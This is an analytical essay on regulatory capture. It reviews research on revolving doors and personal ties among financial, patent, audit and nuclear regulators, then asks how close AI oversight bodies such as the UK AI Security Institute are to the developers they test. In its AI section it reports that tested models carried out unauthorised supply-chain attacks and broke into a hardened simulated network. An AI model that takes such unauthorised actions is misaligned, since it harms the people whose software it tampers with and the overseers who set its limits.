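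Economists have two main theories of how the prospect of a job in industry affects an official. In the first, which they call rent seeking or a quid pro quo, she goes easy on companies in the hope that one of them will hire her. In the second, she enforces the rules strictly and thoroughly to show her skill, because companies want to hire people who know the rules well. Neither theory depends on friendship, so a researcher who finds that officials favour the companies they later join has to work out whether they liked the people there or wanted the salary.

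deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, looked for signs of either theory among lawyers at the SEC. They collected the career histories of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end, 58 percent were still at the SEC, 31 percent had left for private law firms and 11 percent had gone elsewhere. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, by whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution and by whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. They ignored whether the SEC won, because 93 percent of the cases ended in a settlement.

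SEC lawyers who later joined law firms were associated with larger damages in cases that had damages, but did not differ on the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of charges against the chief executive. The association was stronger for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile on that measure went with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. These firms seem to have hired the more aggressive enforcers, even though they had the most to gain from lenient ones.

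Some enforcement outcomes were weaker, though, where one might expect personal connections to matter most. This happened when the lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, and when the law firms involved employed many former SEC lawyers. I would not rely on these results, because they appeared for only some outcomes in a long series of tests.

The bigger difficulty is that deHaan and colleagues could see only cases that the SEC had filed, because the agency does not publish the names of companies it investigated and let go. Lawyers who quietly dropped marginal cases would look tougher on average, since only their stronger cases would be counted. The researchers tried to address this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found no sign of leniency. DeHaan has also said that the lawyers who left may have picked the easiest cases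 to win. The New York Times quoted Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, as saying that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before an investigation reached litigation. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, called the study interesting and creative but thought its limitations were too great for meaningful conclusions.

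Platt (2021) presents evidence that is hard to reconcile with the theory that toughness advertises skill. Law firms that sue companies on behalf of investors should value skill at suing companies at least as much as defence firms do. Yet none of the SEC enforcement lawyers Platt identified in 2015 left to do that work, and none of the ten leading firms on the investors' side employed anyone with recent SEC experience to do it. Defence firms may pay better or have more use for someone who knows how the SEC works from the inside, and they may also value contacts there.

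Bank regulators seem to fit the skill theory, at least in aggregate data. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a professional networking website to trace about 34,000 careers over some 25 years. They compared moves between regulators and the private sector with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year, such as orders to stop a practice or the withdrawal of deposit insurance. When enforcement was intense, more officials left for the private sector, and even more people joined the regulators. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left. Lucca and colleagues suggest that people join to learn the new rules and then sell what they have learned. On this theory the danger is that regulators come to favour complicated rules, which make their knowledge more valuable.

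The researchers rightly call their own test somewhat naïve. When regulators crack down, banks need people who understand the crackdown, and they may still hire the agency's most lenient official. State totals cannot show whether an individual examiner went easy on a particular bank.

Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves legal protection, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications. They aren't enforcers, but they have similar discretion because supervisors mostly approve junior examiners' decisions without much checking. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million applications to the examiner who decided each one and to any firm that later hired that examiner. Within each specialised group, the patent office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners could not easily choose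 strong applications from firms they favoured.

Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. These estimates hold after accounting for each examiner's overall generosity and the overall strength of each firm's applications. Later inventors cited these patents 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

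Further tests suggest that examiners favoured firms more in the hope of a job than out of friendship. Examiners also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to firms in the same postal district as their future employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann take these to be firms the examiners might have hoped to join. Examiners who later left the patent office granted more patents to firms near their old university, and the university's location predicted where they would end up working. Examiners who stayed showed no such favouritism, though they should have if the cause were fondness for a familiar place or its people. The favouritism was also strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners.

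Tabakovic and Wollmann note that nobody need have made a deal, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would leave the same pattern in the records. An examiner might learn from older colleagues that it is unwise to annoy firms the examiner may need later.

The patent and SEC results conflict less than they seem to. DeHaan and colleagues asked whether officials who leave are tougher in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether officials are softer on the firms that hire them. Both can be true of the same person. Elisabeth Kempf of the University of Chicago found a similar pattern among credit rating analysts, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. Analysts who left for investment banks were more accurate than their peers overall, but less accurate about the companies they eventually joined. Kempf had few examples of analysts rating a future employer, and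 she thinks the revolving door may do more good than harm.

This trade-off may be acceptable for a regulator that oversees hundreds of companies, because an official who is strict with 300 companies and lenient with one does the public more good than harm. It is less acceptable where there are only a few possible employers, because the company she hopes to join may then be a large share of her work.

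When an American financial firm announced that it had hired a former regulator as an executive, its shares rose that day by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry, according to *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, which covers 2001 to 2015. The rise suggests that investors valued these hires, but they could have expected either favours or expertise. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research up to then inconclusive on whether departures of SEC staff had weakened enforcement.

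### Shared towns and former employers

A few newer studies measure regulators' ties to people from their hometown or to firms they used to work for. The hope of a future job cannot explain leniency towards these people and firms.

The most informative study is about government auditors in China, where each province has a chief auditor who examines the accounts of city governments. In *Hometown Ties and the Quality of Government Monitoring*, Chu, Fisman and colleagues (2021) compared audits of the same city under chief auditors who came from there and chief auditors who didn't. Auditors found 38 percent less questionable money when the chief auditor was a local. Because each city was compared with itself, the gap can't be explained by some cities being more honest than others.

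Chu and colleagues reject the innocent explanation that city officials might behave better under an auditor who knows the place and would catch them. They do so partly because state-owned companies in those cities manipulated their reported earnings more under a hometown auditor. If the companies had thought that auditor was more likely to catch them, they should have done it less.

The effect was about the same throughout an auditor's time in office. It was smaller in audits that the province's Organization Department, the Communist Party body in charge of officials' careers, ordered when a city's top officials left. Auditors may take more care when a powerful body is waiting for the results, or they may find it easier to be frank about someone who has already left. The difference matters because a regulator can arrange for someone powerful to read its reports but can't easily wait until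 the people it examines have left.

Hometown ties matter more in China than in many countries, and a chief auditor may also want support from local politicians. These are reasons not to apply the 38 percent figure to inspectors elsewhere. But the figure is large, and it is based on money that real officials did or did not report.

The closest American counterpart is a study of SEC accountants who review companies' published accounts, many of whom used to work for the big accounting firms that audit those companies. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) examines reviews in which the reviewer's old employer did the audit. In a summary for the McCombs School of Business at the University of Texas, one of the three researchers explains that a reviewer who used to work for Deloitte, for instance, is less likely to detect an error in a company's accounts when Deloitte was the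 auditor. The reviewers had no financial stake in their old firms or continuing relationship with them, and the effect faded as they spent more years at the SEC.

This looks like loyalty, but it could also come from habits learned at the firm. An accountant who trained there will tend to check what the firm checks and miss what it misses. She may also trust its work because she remembers how careful everyone was. Both habits would fade with time, as the effect did. The cause hardly matters for enforcement, because an undetected error goes unpunished whatever the reason it was missed. It does matter for the remedy, because a second reviewer from the same firm would not help if the problem is shared training.

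DeHaan and colleagues had looked for a similar effect among SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and found no systematic difference in their cases. Their sample was small, at 195 lawyer-case pairings, and it grouped all former private lawyers together, whereas Kubic and colleagues could match a reviewer with a particular former employer. As with the patent examiners, the bias shows up when researchers look for favouritism towards a specific firm, and it is easy to miss in an average.

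Ties among the people who do the checking may also matter. In Chinese accounting firms, one auditor does the audit and another reviews it. Deng, Zhang and Liu found in *Auditors’ hometown ties and audit quality* that audits from 2007 to 2019 were of lower quality when the two came from the same place. They think the shared origin weakened the reviewer's scrutiny. These are private firms, not regulators, but a supervisor who reviews an inspector's report is in much the same position as the reviewing auditor.

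Being near people does not always make an official kinder to them. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen studied analysts who rate the bonds of American states and cities. Analysts gave higher ratings to borrowers in the state where they had grown up, but the generous ones had moved away. Those who still lived there were harsher. Kimberly Cornaggia told Chicago Booth that people who leave a place remember the happy things about it. Those who stay presumably also know its problems. Continuing contact gives an official more sympathy and more information, and the information can outweigh the sympathy.

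### The oil inspectors of Lake Charles

Two American offices are often cited as examples of regulators who got too close to industry. In both, the effect of friendship is hard to separate from other causes.

At the Minerals Management Service's office in Lake Charles, some inspectors had lifelong friends on the oil platforms they checked. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported that inspectors there had accepted hunting and fishing trips and tickets to sporting events from companies. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. Much of the gift-taking had stopped after 2007, when the agency dismissed a regional supervisor over a gift.

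The report concerned the Lake Charles district, but the New Orleans district oversaw the Deepwater Horizon well. Many people connected the report to the explosion because it appeared weeks later. The inspector general's findings also can't separate the effects of friendship, free trips and job offers, since the inspectors had all three at once. An old friend's invitation to go fishing, for example, may be both a friendly gesture and an attempt to win favorable treatment.

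Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of public administration, thinks the agency's failures had more to do with its conflicting aims than with its staff's ties to the industry. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties worth billions of dollars a year to the government, and policed safety. On his account, the agency put revenue and production ahead of safety because the politicians it answered to rewarded that, and staff with no ties to the industry would have had the same priorities.

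Carrigan's explanation better accounts for the agency's national choices, such as how many inspectors it employed and how quickly it issued permits. It doesn't explain how an inspector on a particular platform decided whether to write up a faulty valve that a childhood friend was responsible for. Pressure from Washington to keep the oil flowing would also have made it easier for him to overlook the valve, because his superiors were unlikely to ask about it.

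### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks, and around the time of the financial crisis its examiners worked full time inside them. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers. Beim interviewed about two dozen people and described staff who deferred to the banks, looked for consensus and were afraid to contradict their bosses. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks. Friendship with bankers could explain the deference to the banks. Fear of the boss is a separate problem, because an examiner who expects her manager to overrule her will go easy even on a bank where she knows no one.

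Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her the following May. She said it did so because she refused to change her finding that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them. In one case, her colleagues prepared to challenge Goldman over a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that the senior Fed official on the team considered legal but shady, but then raised it only mildly. Afterwards a colleague worried that pressing harder would discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals.

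The New York Fed said it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and that it bases decisions about staff on their performance. A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014, mainly because the guidance she relied on did not count as a law or regulation under the whistleblower protection statute. The court therefore never decided whether her finding about Goldman was correct. Her critics can reasonably say that, as a new examiner, she may have misjudged the policy, and that her superiors were entitled to disagree with her.

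The recordings are better evidence of timidity than of friendship. The colleague who worried about discouraging Goldman was thinking about information that the examiners needed and the bank controlled. Segarra was new, while her colleagues had dealt with the bank for longer, so the contrast between them could mean that familiarity softens people. It could equally mean that her colleagues had learned which arguments their superiors would support.

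Dudley disputed the idea that the Fed should behave like the police. He compared its role to that of a fire warden, who makes sure the building won't burn down. Brookings, the Washington research institute, still cites him as an opponent of the police analogy. Dudley was describing the compliance style of enforcement, and a supervisor who sincerely believed in it would sound on tape much like one who had been captured by the industry.

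Aaron Klein and Cameron Connell of Brookings found that the Fed's formal enforcement actions had fallen by about half since the COVID-19 pandemic, Banking Dive reported, although the number of banks it supervised had fallen less than at the two other main federal bank regulators. Banks may be obeying the rules better, or supervisors may be looking less hard or punishing less. Counts of enforcement actions can't distinguish between these explanations, for the same reason that Grabosky and Braithwaite's conviction figures couldn't. Distinguishing between them would take a comparison of how different examiners treated the same bank, like Chu and colleagues' comparison of chief auditors in the same city.

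## How close are AI oversight bodies to the companies they examine?

Nobody has yet compared how different examiners treat the same AI company. As of late 2026 there would be little to compare, because the officials who know frontier developers best, in Britain and the United States, test models by agreement and cannot punish anyone, and most officials who can seek a fine seldom meet the people who build the models. The evidence on AI is therefore mostly about the ties themselves, such as officials' previous jobs and their difficulty criticising a friend's employer.

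### Who can test and who can fine

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. It has tested models before their release since early 2024, but no law obliges developers to let it in. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations" on its list of publications, and it has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the voice company ElevenLabs. In the department's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister praised the institute for working directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before many people use the models. Officials added that the institute's main report was not meant to recommend policy. This is a compliance style of oversight without sanctions. AISI can embarrass a company by publishing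 what it finds, and it can warn ministers, but it can't order the company to do anything.

The American counterpart opened as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes that the government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department and also tests by agreement. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that it has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release. The White House finished that framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not check what the companies had agreed to.

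CAISSI is also in a weak position. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Spanish version, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, adds that the centre hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. It puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

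The European AI Office has much stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of their use.

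Two American states have also passed laws on frontier AI developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Body | How it learns about a model | What it can do to a company |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests it, if the developer agrees | Publish findings and advise ministers |
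| US centre (CAISSI) | Tests it, if the developer agrees | Advise the government |
| European AI Office | Can demand documents and access | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal |
| California attorney general | Published plans; incident reports sent to the state's emergency office | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York attorney general (from 2027) | Published plans; reports to a new office in the financial regulator | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |

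A state attorney general prosecutes landlords, drug companies and car dealers as well as AI developers, and employs few people who have trained a model. Under Donald Black's theory, this social distance from the AI industry should make it easier to go to court. But attorneys general do not test models, so they depend on what companies report, what whistleblowers tell them or what the testers choose to publish.

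Of the five bodies, only the European AI Office both deals regularly with a handful of developers and can have them fined. Friendships between its staff and developers could therefore most directly prevent an enforcement action, but most of the evidence about closeness comes from Britain and the United States.

### Careers, towns and friendships

Several of AISI's senior staff used to work for companies whose models they now test. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer in 2024, had led a governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In early 2024 the institute announced that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and a few months later it announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Some of its leaders came from elsewhere, including Adam Beaumont,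 its director at the end of 2025, who came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Paul Christiano's career shows how small this field is. He worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. One of its projects became METR, now one of the best-known independent evaluators (non-governmental organisations that test AI models made by others). He then became head of safety at the American centre. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer that traces these links, adds that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. That foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for very powerful AI. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder.

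Such a career is not improper, and few people could have brought more knowledge to the job. But someone with that background would know people at a developer, an evaluator and a major funder, and would probably hear complaints from all of them if a report caused offence.

According to Transformer, it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without several close friends, co-workers or lovers in their own office or at a frontier lab. Funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, above all London, Berkeley and San Francisco, and some researchers live with, date and socialise online with only each other. The article's sources generally thought that people handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith. The ties also let people share information quickly in a field where a result can be out of date within months,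 and it is natural that a few people who worked on an unfashionable problem for a decade got to know each other.

That description mostly concerns researchers at non-profits and companies. It applies to officials to the extent that governments hire from the same group, as they have for some of the most senior jobs. Rank-and-file testers may be different, and nobody seems to have published figures on where they worked before or whom they know.

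In experiments by Waytz and colleagues, close friendship made people far more lenient than acquaintance did. An official who spent years at OpenAI and still has friends there has a stronger tie than a mines inspector who sees the same manager every month. If the experiments carry over to regulators at all, we should expect the larger effect in AI testing.

Joint work also ties oversight bodies to industry. FedScoop describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions meant to measure how far AI models would help someone with an ambiguous and possibly dangerous request. CAISI developed it with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. The collaboration gives a government that lacks expertise a better test, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. But officials and a supplier to the industry now both want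 the test to be well regarded.

### What people in the field say about criticising developers

People who work on AI safety have described these pressures in online essays and anonymous interviews. Some say they soften their opinion of a company when a friend works there, because they don't want to tell the friend that the job may be doing harm, especially when they aren't sure it is. Others expect to apply for a job at one of the companies and would rather not be on record as critics. People also worry that a quarrel with the field's main funder could shut them out of the field for good, because so much of the money comes from it.

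Relational distance may help explain why, according to these discussions, far less evaluation gets published of AI safety organisations than of charities working on malaria or poverty. The evaluators who publish detailed judgements of those charities did not start out as friends of the managers, whereas people who might evaluate AI safety organisations often go to the same conferences as the staff they would be judging. AI safety work may also be harder to evaluate, since no one can count the deaths it has prevented. At least one critic of the companies found it easier to criticise them after spending time in London and Washington, away from the Bay Area, but acknowledged that living in those cities first might have produced a different bias.

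Critics direct their sharpest complaints at the evaluators, arguing that they depend on developers for access to models, publicly call the companies partners, and have staff who privately fear losing access if they speak out. That fear would be a reason for silence even without social ties between the two sides. Defenders reply that expertise is scarce, that financial regulators also hire from the industry they police, and that critics should point to a particular bad decision rather than a list of former employers. Some people who have published critical assessments of AI companies say that senior figures in the field welcomed them.

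All of this evidence is testimony from people who chose to speak up. Many of them are anonymous, and some later changed their minds about what they had said. Nobody has surveyed a representative group of evaluators or officials. Most of the accounts also mix friendship with hopes of a job, grants and access, often as one person's reasons for staying silent on a single occasion. The accounts are good evidence that some people in this field feel unable to criticise a friend's employer, but they don't show how common the feeling is, or that any official has changed a finding because of it.

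### What researchers have counted

The interviews that Wei and colleagues held in January and February 2024 come closest to a systematic study of social influence on AI policy. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry might exert influence, including Kwak's three kinds of cultural capture, and asked which mattered most at the time.

Seven of the experts worried about status. They described politicians who wanted to be near a famous chief executive, and companies that presented "the builders" as the only people who understand the technology well enough to judge its risks. The experts discussed relationships less. They thought personal networks were an important tool for lobbyists, and one attributed a particular executive's influence partly to knowing so many people and being personable. They rarely mentioned identity, which they thought mattered mainly along party lines,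 and none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as bank regulators had identified with banks.

This result is weak evidence against the idea that friendship already shapes AI oversight. The only two interviewees in government roles were a current and a former congressional staffer, so the interviewees were poorly placed to know what happens inside a testing institute. Officials also had almost no opportunity to be lenient, because no country in the study was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The experts talked mostly about the content of laws.

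The interviews contain some evidence about private auditors. One expert thought AI auditors were open to influence because they are invited to, or speak at, the same events as the companies. Another recalled asking a small circle of people at an academic conference, who were very critical of corporate influence, how many of them had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. The story could show how common ties to the company are, or that such ties don't always prevent people from criticising the industry.

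Some experts did not think the revolving door was a major problem yet, but others expected the problem to grow once rules were in force. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts either had links to the industry or would want a job in it after leaving government.

Wei and colleagues also list possible remedies by kind of influence. To counter the revolving door, they suggest stricter ethics reviews and better pay for regulators. For group identity, their table has only a note that more research is needed, and it lists no separate remedies for relationships or status.

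In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane and her co-authors listed 27 ways companies or governments can bend regulation, then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about AI policy. Half were of the ten most common types, which mostly involved shaping public debate, breaking or stretching existing laws, and lobbying. Ten instances involved the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of those ten, the official still owned a stake in a company while in office.

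None of the 27 types covers friendship, shared identity or deference to high-status people. The closest are private meetings and the revolving door. The count therefore cannot show that friendship is rare, because it had no category for it. News agencies would also seldom know about such ties, such as an inspector having once shared an office with the head of safety. The articles also clustered around summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, when governments were writing rules rather than enforcing them.

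The figures depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection they had compiled and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters reports. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, and lobbying in 40 percent and 3 percent. Two people read each article separately. They initially agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100, then discussed the rest until they agreed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* states that it does not measure how much capture there is.

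### The agencies that never prosecuted

Without direct evidence of how close AI oversight bodies are to developers, the nearest comparison is with the Australian agencies that oversaw a few large companies and hardly ever took any of them to court. Some frontier developers, such as Google and Microsoft, are among the largest companies in the world. Oversight bodies are in constant contact with developers, because developers release models every few months and each one needs a new round of tests.

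This comparison is an inference. The Australian agencies had powers that they chose not to use, while AISI and CAISI have none, so the comparison only really fits the European AI Office. Even there, an official may hesitate to fine Google because of the company's lawyers rather than because of friendships with its staff.

Testing a model also leaves less to personal judgement than inspecting a mine. A mines inspector has to decide whether the manager seems well-meaning, while an AI tester can run the same task twelve times and count the successes. Choosing what to test, how hard to push the model, what to publish and how to word it still takes judgement, but a colleague can rerun the test and get a number that doesn't depend on anyone's friendships.

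The AI Office's distance from California may help it, since most frontier developers are American and few of the Office's staff can have started their careers alongside people at OpenAI. The Office may be more vulnerable to influence from Europe's own companies. Experts told Wei and colleagues that lobbyists in Europe were appealing to national interests to win favourable rules for local firms, and two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister. He was known as a critic of the technology industry, but after leaving office he co-founded Mistral, a French developer, and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements of the AI Act. If social ties matter in Brussels, the AI Office would probably be gentler with Mistral than with an American company that had committed the same breach. A wish to help European industry would produce the same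 pattern, though, so even a clear difference would not prove that social ties were the cause.

Senior members of the European Commission have a lot of contact with industry. One expert said that industry accounted for 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI in 2023. The AI Act was still being negotiated then, and the figure doesn't show how the same people would treat a breach of it.

### The institute's findings on OpenAI and Anthropic

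The best evidence against the argument comes from AISI, which has close ties to developers and still publishes unflattering things about their models.

On 1 December 2026 the institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a typical cost of $168 and a typical time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models received only an objective and did their own security research to reach it.

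The institute also disclosed that a setup error had given the models a better starting position than it intended, and that it had run the tests with the models' safeguards off and no security team watching the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the institute as calling the results evidence of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

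This was blunt, but it did not contradict OpenAI, which had already announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal, which is close to what the institute observed. The institute also needed OpenAI's help with the test, because only the company could supply a version of the model with its safeguards off. And a finding that a model is extraordinarily capable can be good publicity for its maker, even when the capability is alarming.

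Two of the institute's earlier publications are less flattering to the companies. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the same kind of attack during the institute's own testing. A company might advertise its model's hacking skill, but it is unlikely to advertise that the model carries out unauthorised attacks, or does so more often than earlier models.

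An institute that has former OpenAI staff in senior posts and depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access has published a finding that OpenAI would probably have preferred to keep private. This is evidence against the claim that close ties make public criticism impossible. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because publishing a test result is very different from seeking a fine that might lead to an old colleague losing their job. Outsiders also see only what the institute decides to publish, just as deHaan and colleagues saw only the cases that the SEC had filed, so they would not know if the institute had toned down or dropped a report.

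### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the testing framework rules out any licensing requirement.

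The export-control order was adversarial enforcement, and it came from the department that houses CAISSI. It shows that a government whose testers come from a small, sociable field can still take a product off the market. But the department's leadership decides on export controls, so the order doesn't show what the examiners would have done if the decision had been theirs.

Politics also makes the case hard to interpret. Earlier in 2026 the administration had fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The argument about friendship is that officials go easier on people they like. Harshness towards a company the government was already fighting fits that argument, but would also be expected if officials had judged the models dangerous. Favouritism might explain why OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got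 an order, but so might a difference in the risks their models posed, or OpenAI agreeing more quickly.

Since then the administration has brought the testers closer to the White House. CNA, citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings to please the technology industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Either way, an examiner willing to write a harsh report about a friend's company may now need approval from someone who does not know the friend but has other reasons to want a mild report.

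## Does rotating inspectors between companies keep them independent?

Rotation sends inspectors to a different company or post after a fixed time, which can be before most friendships with company staff have formed. The agency doesn't have to work out which inspectors have grown fond of a company, which it can rarely do, or accuse anyone of anything. Each inspector also knows that a successor will eventually read her files. There is fairly good evidence that rotation reduces bribery, and some evidence that inspectors find less on repeat visits. However, the agency loses some of its inspectors' knowledge with each move.

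Some rotation rules cover every inspector, and others cover only the lead inspector for each company. Bank examiners usually move to another bank, whereas some customs services move officials between offices, according to the anti-corruption centre U4. A thorough handover saves the new inspector months of work, but it also gives the old inspector a chance to pass on a favourable view of the plant manager.

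### Inspectors who live near nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, normally stations two or three resident inspectors at each plant, depending on the number of reactors. They usually live nearby. The programme began in 1978, and Congress soon worried that inspectors who saw the same staff every day would lose their objectivity. The NRC limited them to three years at one plant. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) covers the history of that limit over the next 17 years, and the NRC has changed it twice since.

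| Year | Longest normal stay at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High mortgage rates made moving expensive, and inspectors were leaving |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Congress's auditors warned that forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Managers wanted a fresh look at each plant and a pool of experienced staff |
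| 1998 | 7 years | To save money on moves |
| 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

Each time the NRC lengthened or dropped the limit, it was trying to save money or keep staff. The move to seven years began as a plan to save $1.75 million. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) approved a ten-year limit because compulsory moves made posts hard to fill, and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the Commission's decision, made for the same reason. Callan wrote that the five-year rule "appears to have contributed to maintaining objectivity" but gave no figures. A useful test would be whether inspectors write up fewer violations in their sixth year at a plant than in their third.

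Under the NRC's current *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, inspectors normally stay at a plant for four to ten years. They can return to a previous plant after at least four years on other assignments, but a senior official has to justify the return in writing.

Under the NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025), the old and new inspectors spend at least a week together at the plant. The new inspector reads two years of inspection reports, goes through two years of allegations with a colleague, and meets the plant's managers. The new inspector also meets whoever runs the company's system for employees' safety concerns, which is a way to hear from people other than the managers.

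Besides the time limit, the NRC has other rules to keep inspectors objective. Under its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, inspectors spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and their managers assess their objectivity in every annual review. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, so an inspector who bears a grudge isn't objective either. The NRC's factsheet *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) adds that the agency discourages inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with those employees.

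These measures are easy to neglect when staff are short. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, rates the NRC red, the worst rating, on exposing resident inspectors to other sites. Aird blames that year's government shutdown and expects the rating to recover in 2026. Seven resident offices also fell below 90 percent of planned staffing.

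Limiting how long an inspector stays at one plant may not limit how long they work with the same company. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) investigated an inspector who finished a posting at one plant, spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the same company, and then became resident inspector at the company's neighbouring plant. NRC OIG (2025) found that the assignment broke no rule, but that the NRC's guidance was inconsistent. One manual set a seven-year limit, while another, revised in 2024, let managers approve a second posting at the same plant with no gap.

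Rotating inspectors also doesn't change their superiors' relationships with the industry. In a private meeting in August 2019, people from the nuclear industry asked NRC managers to halt some experiments on a type of electrical fault that can cause fires. A manager who agreed with their criticism of the test procedures stopped the experiments the same day. The NRC later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. NRC OIG doesn't suggest that friendship was behind the decision, but a rotation rule for inspectors can't prevent this kind of quick favour.

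### Banks, auditors and forest rangers

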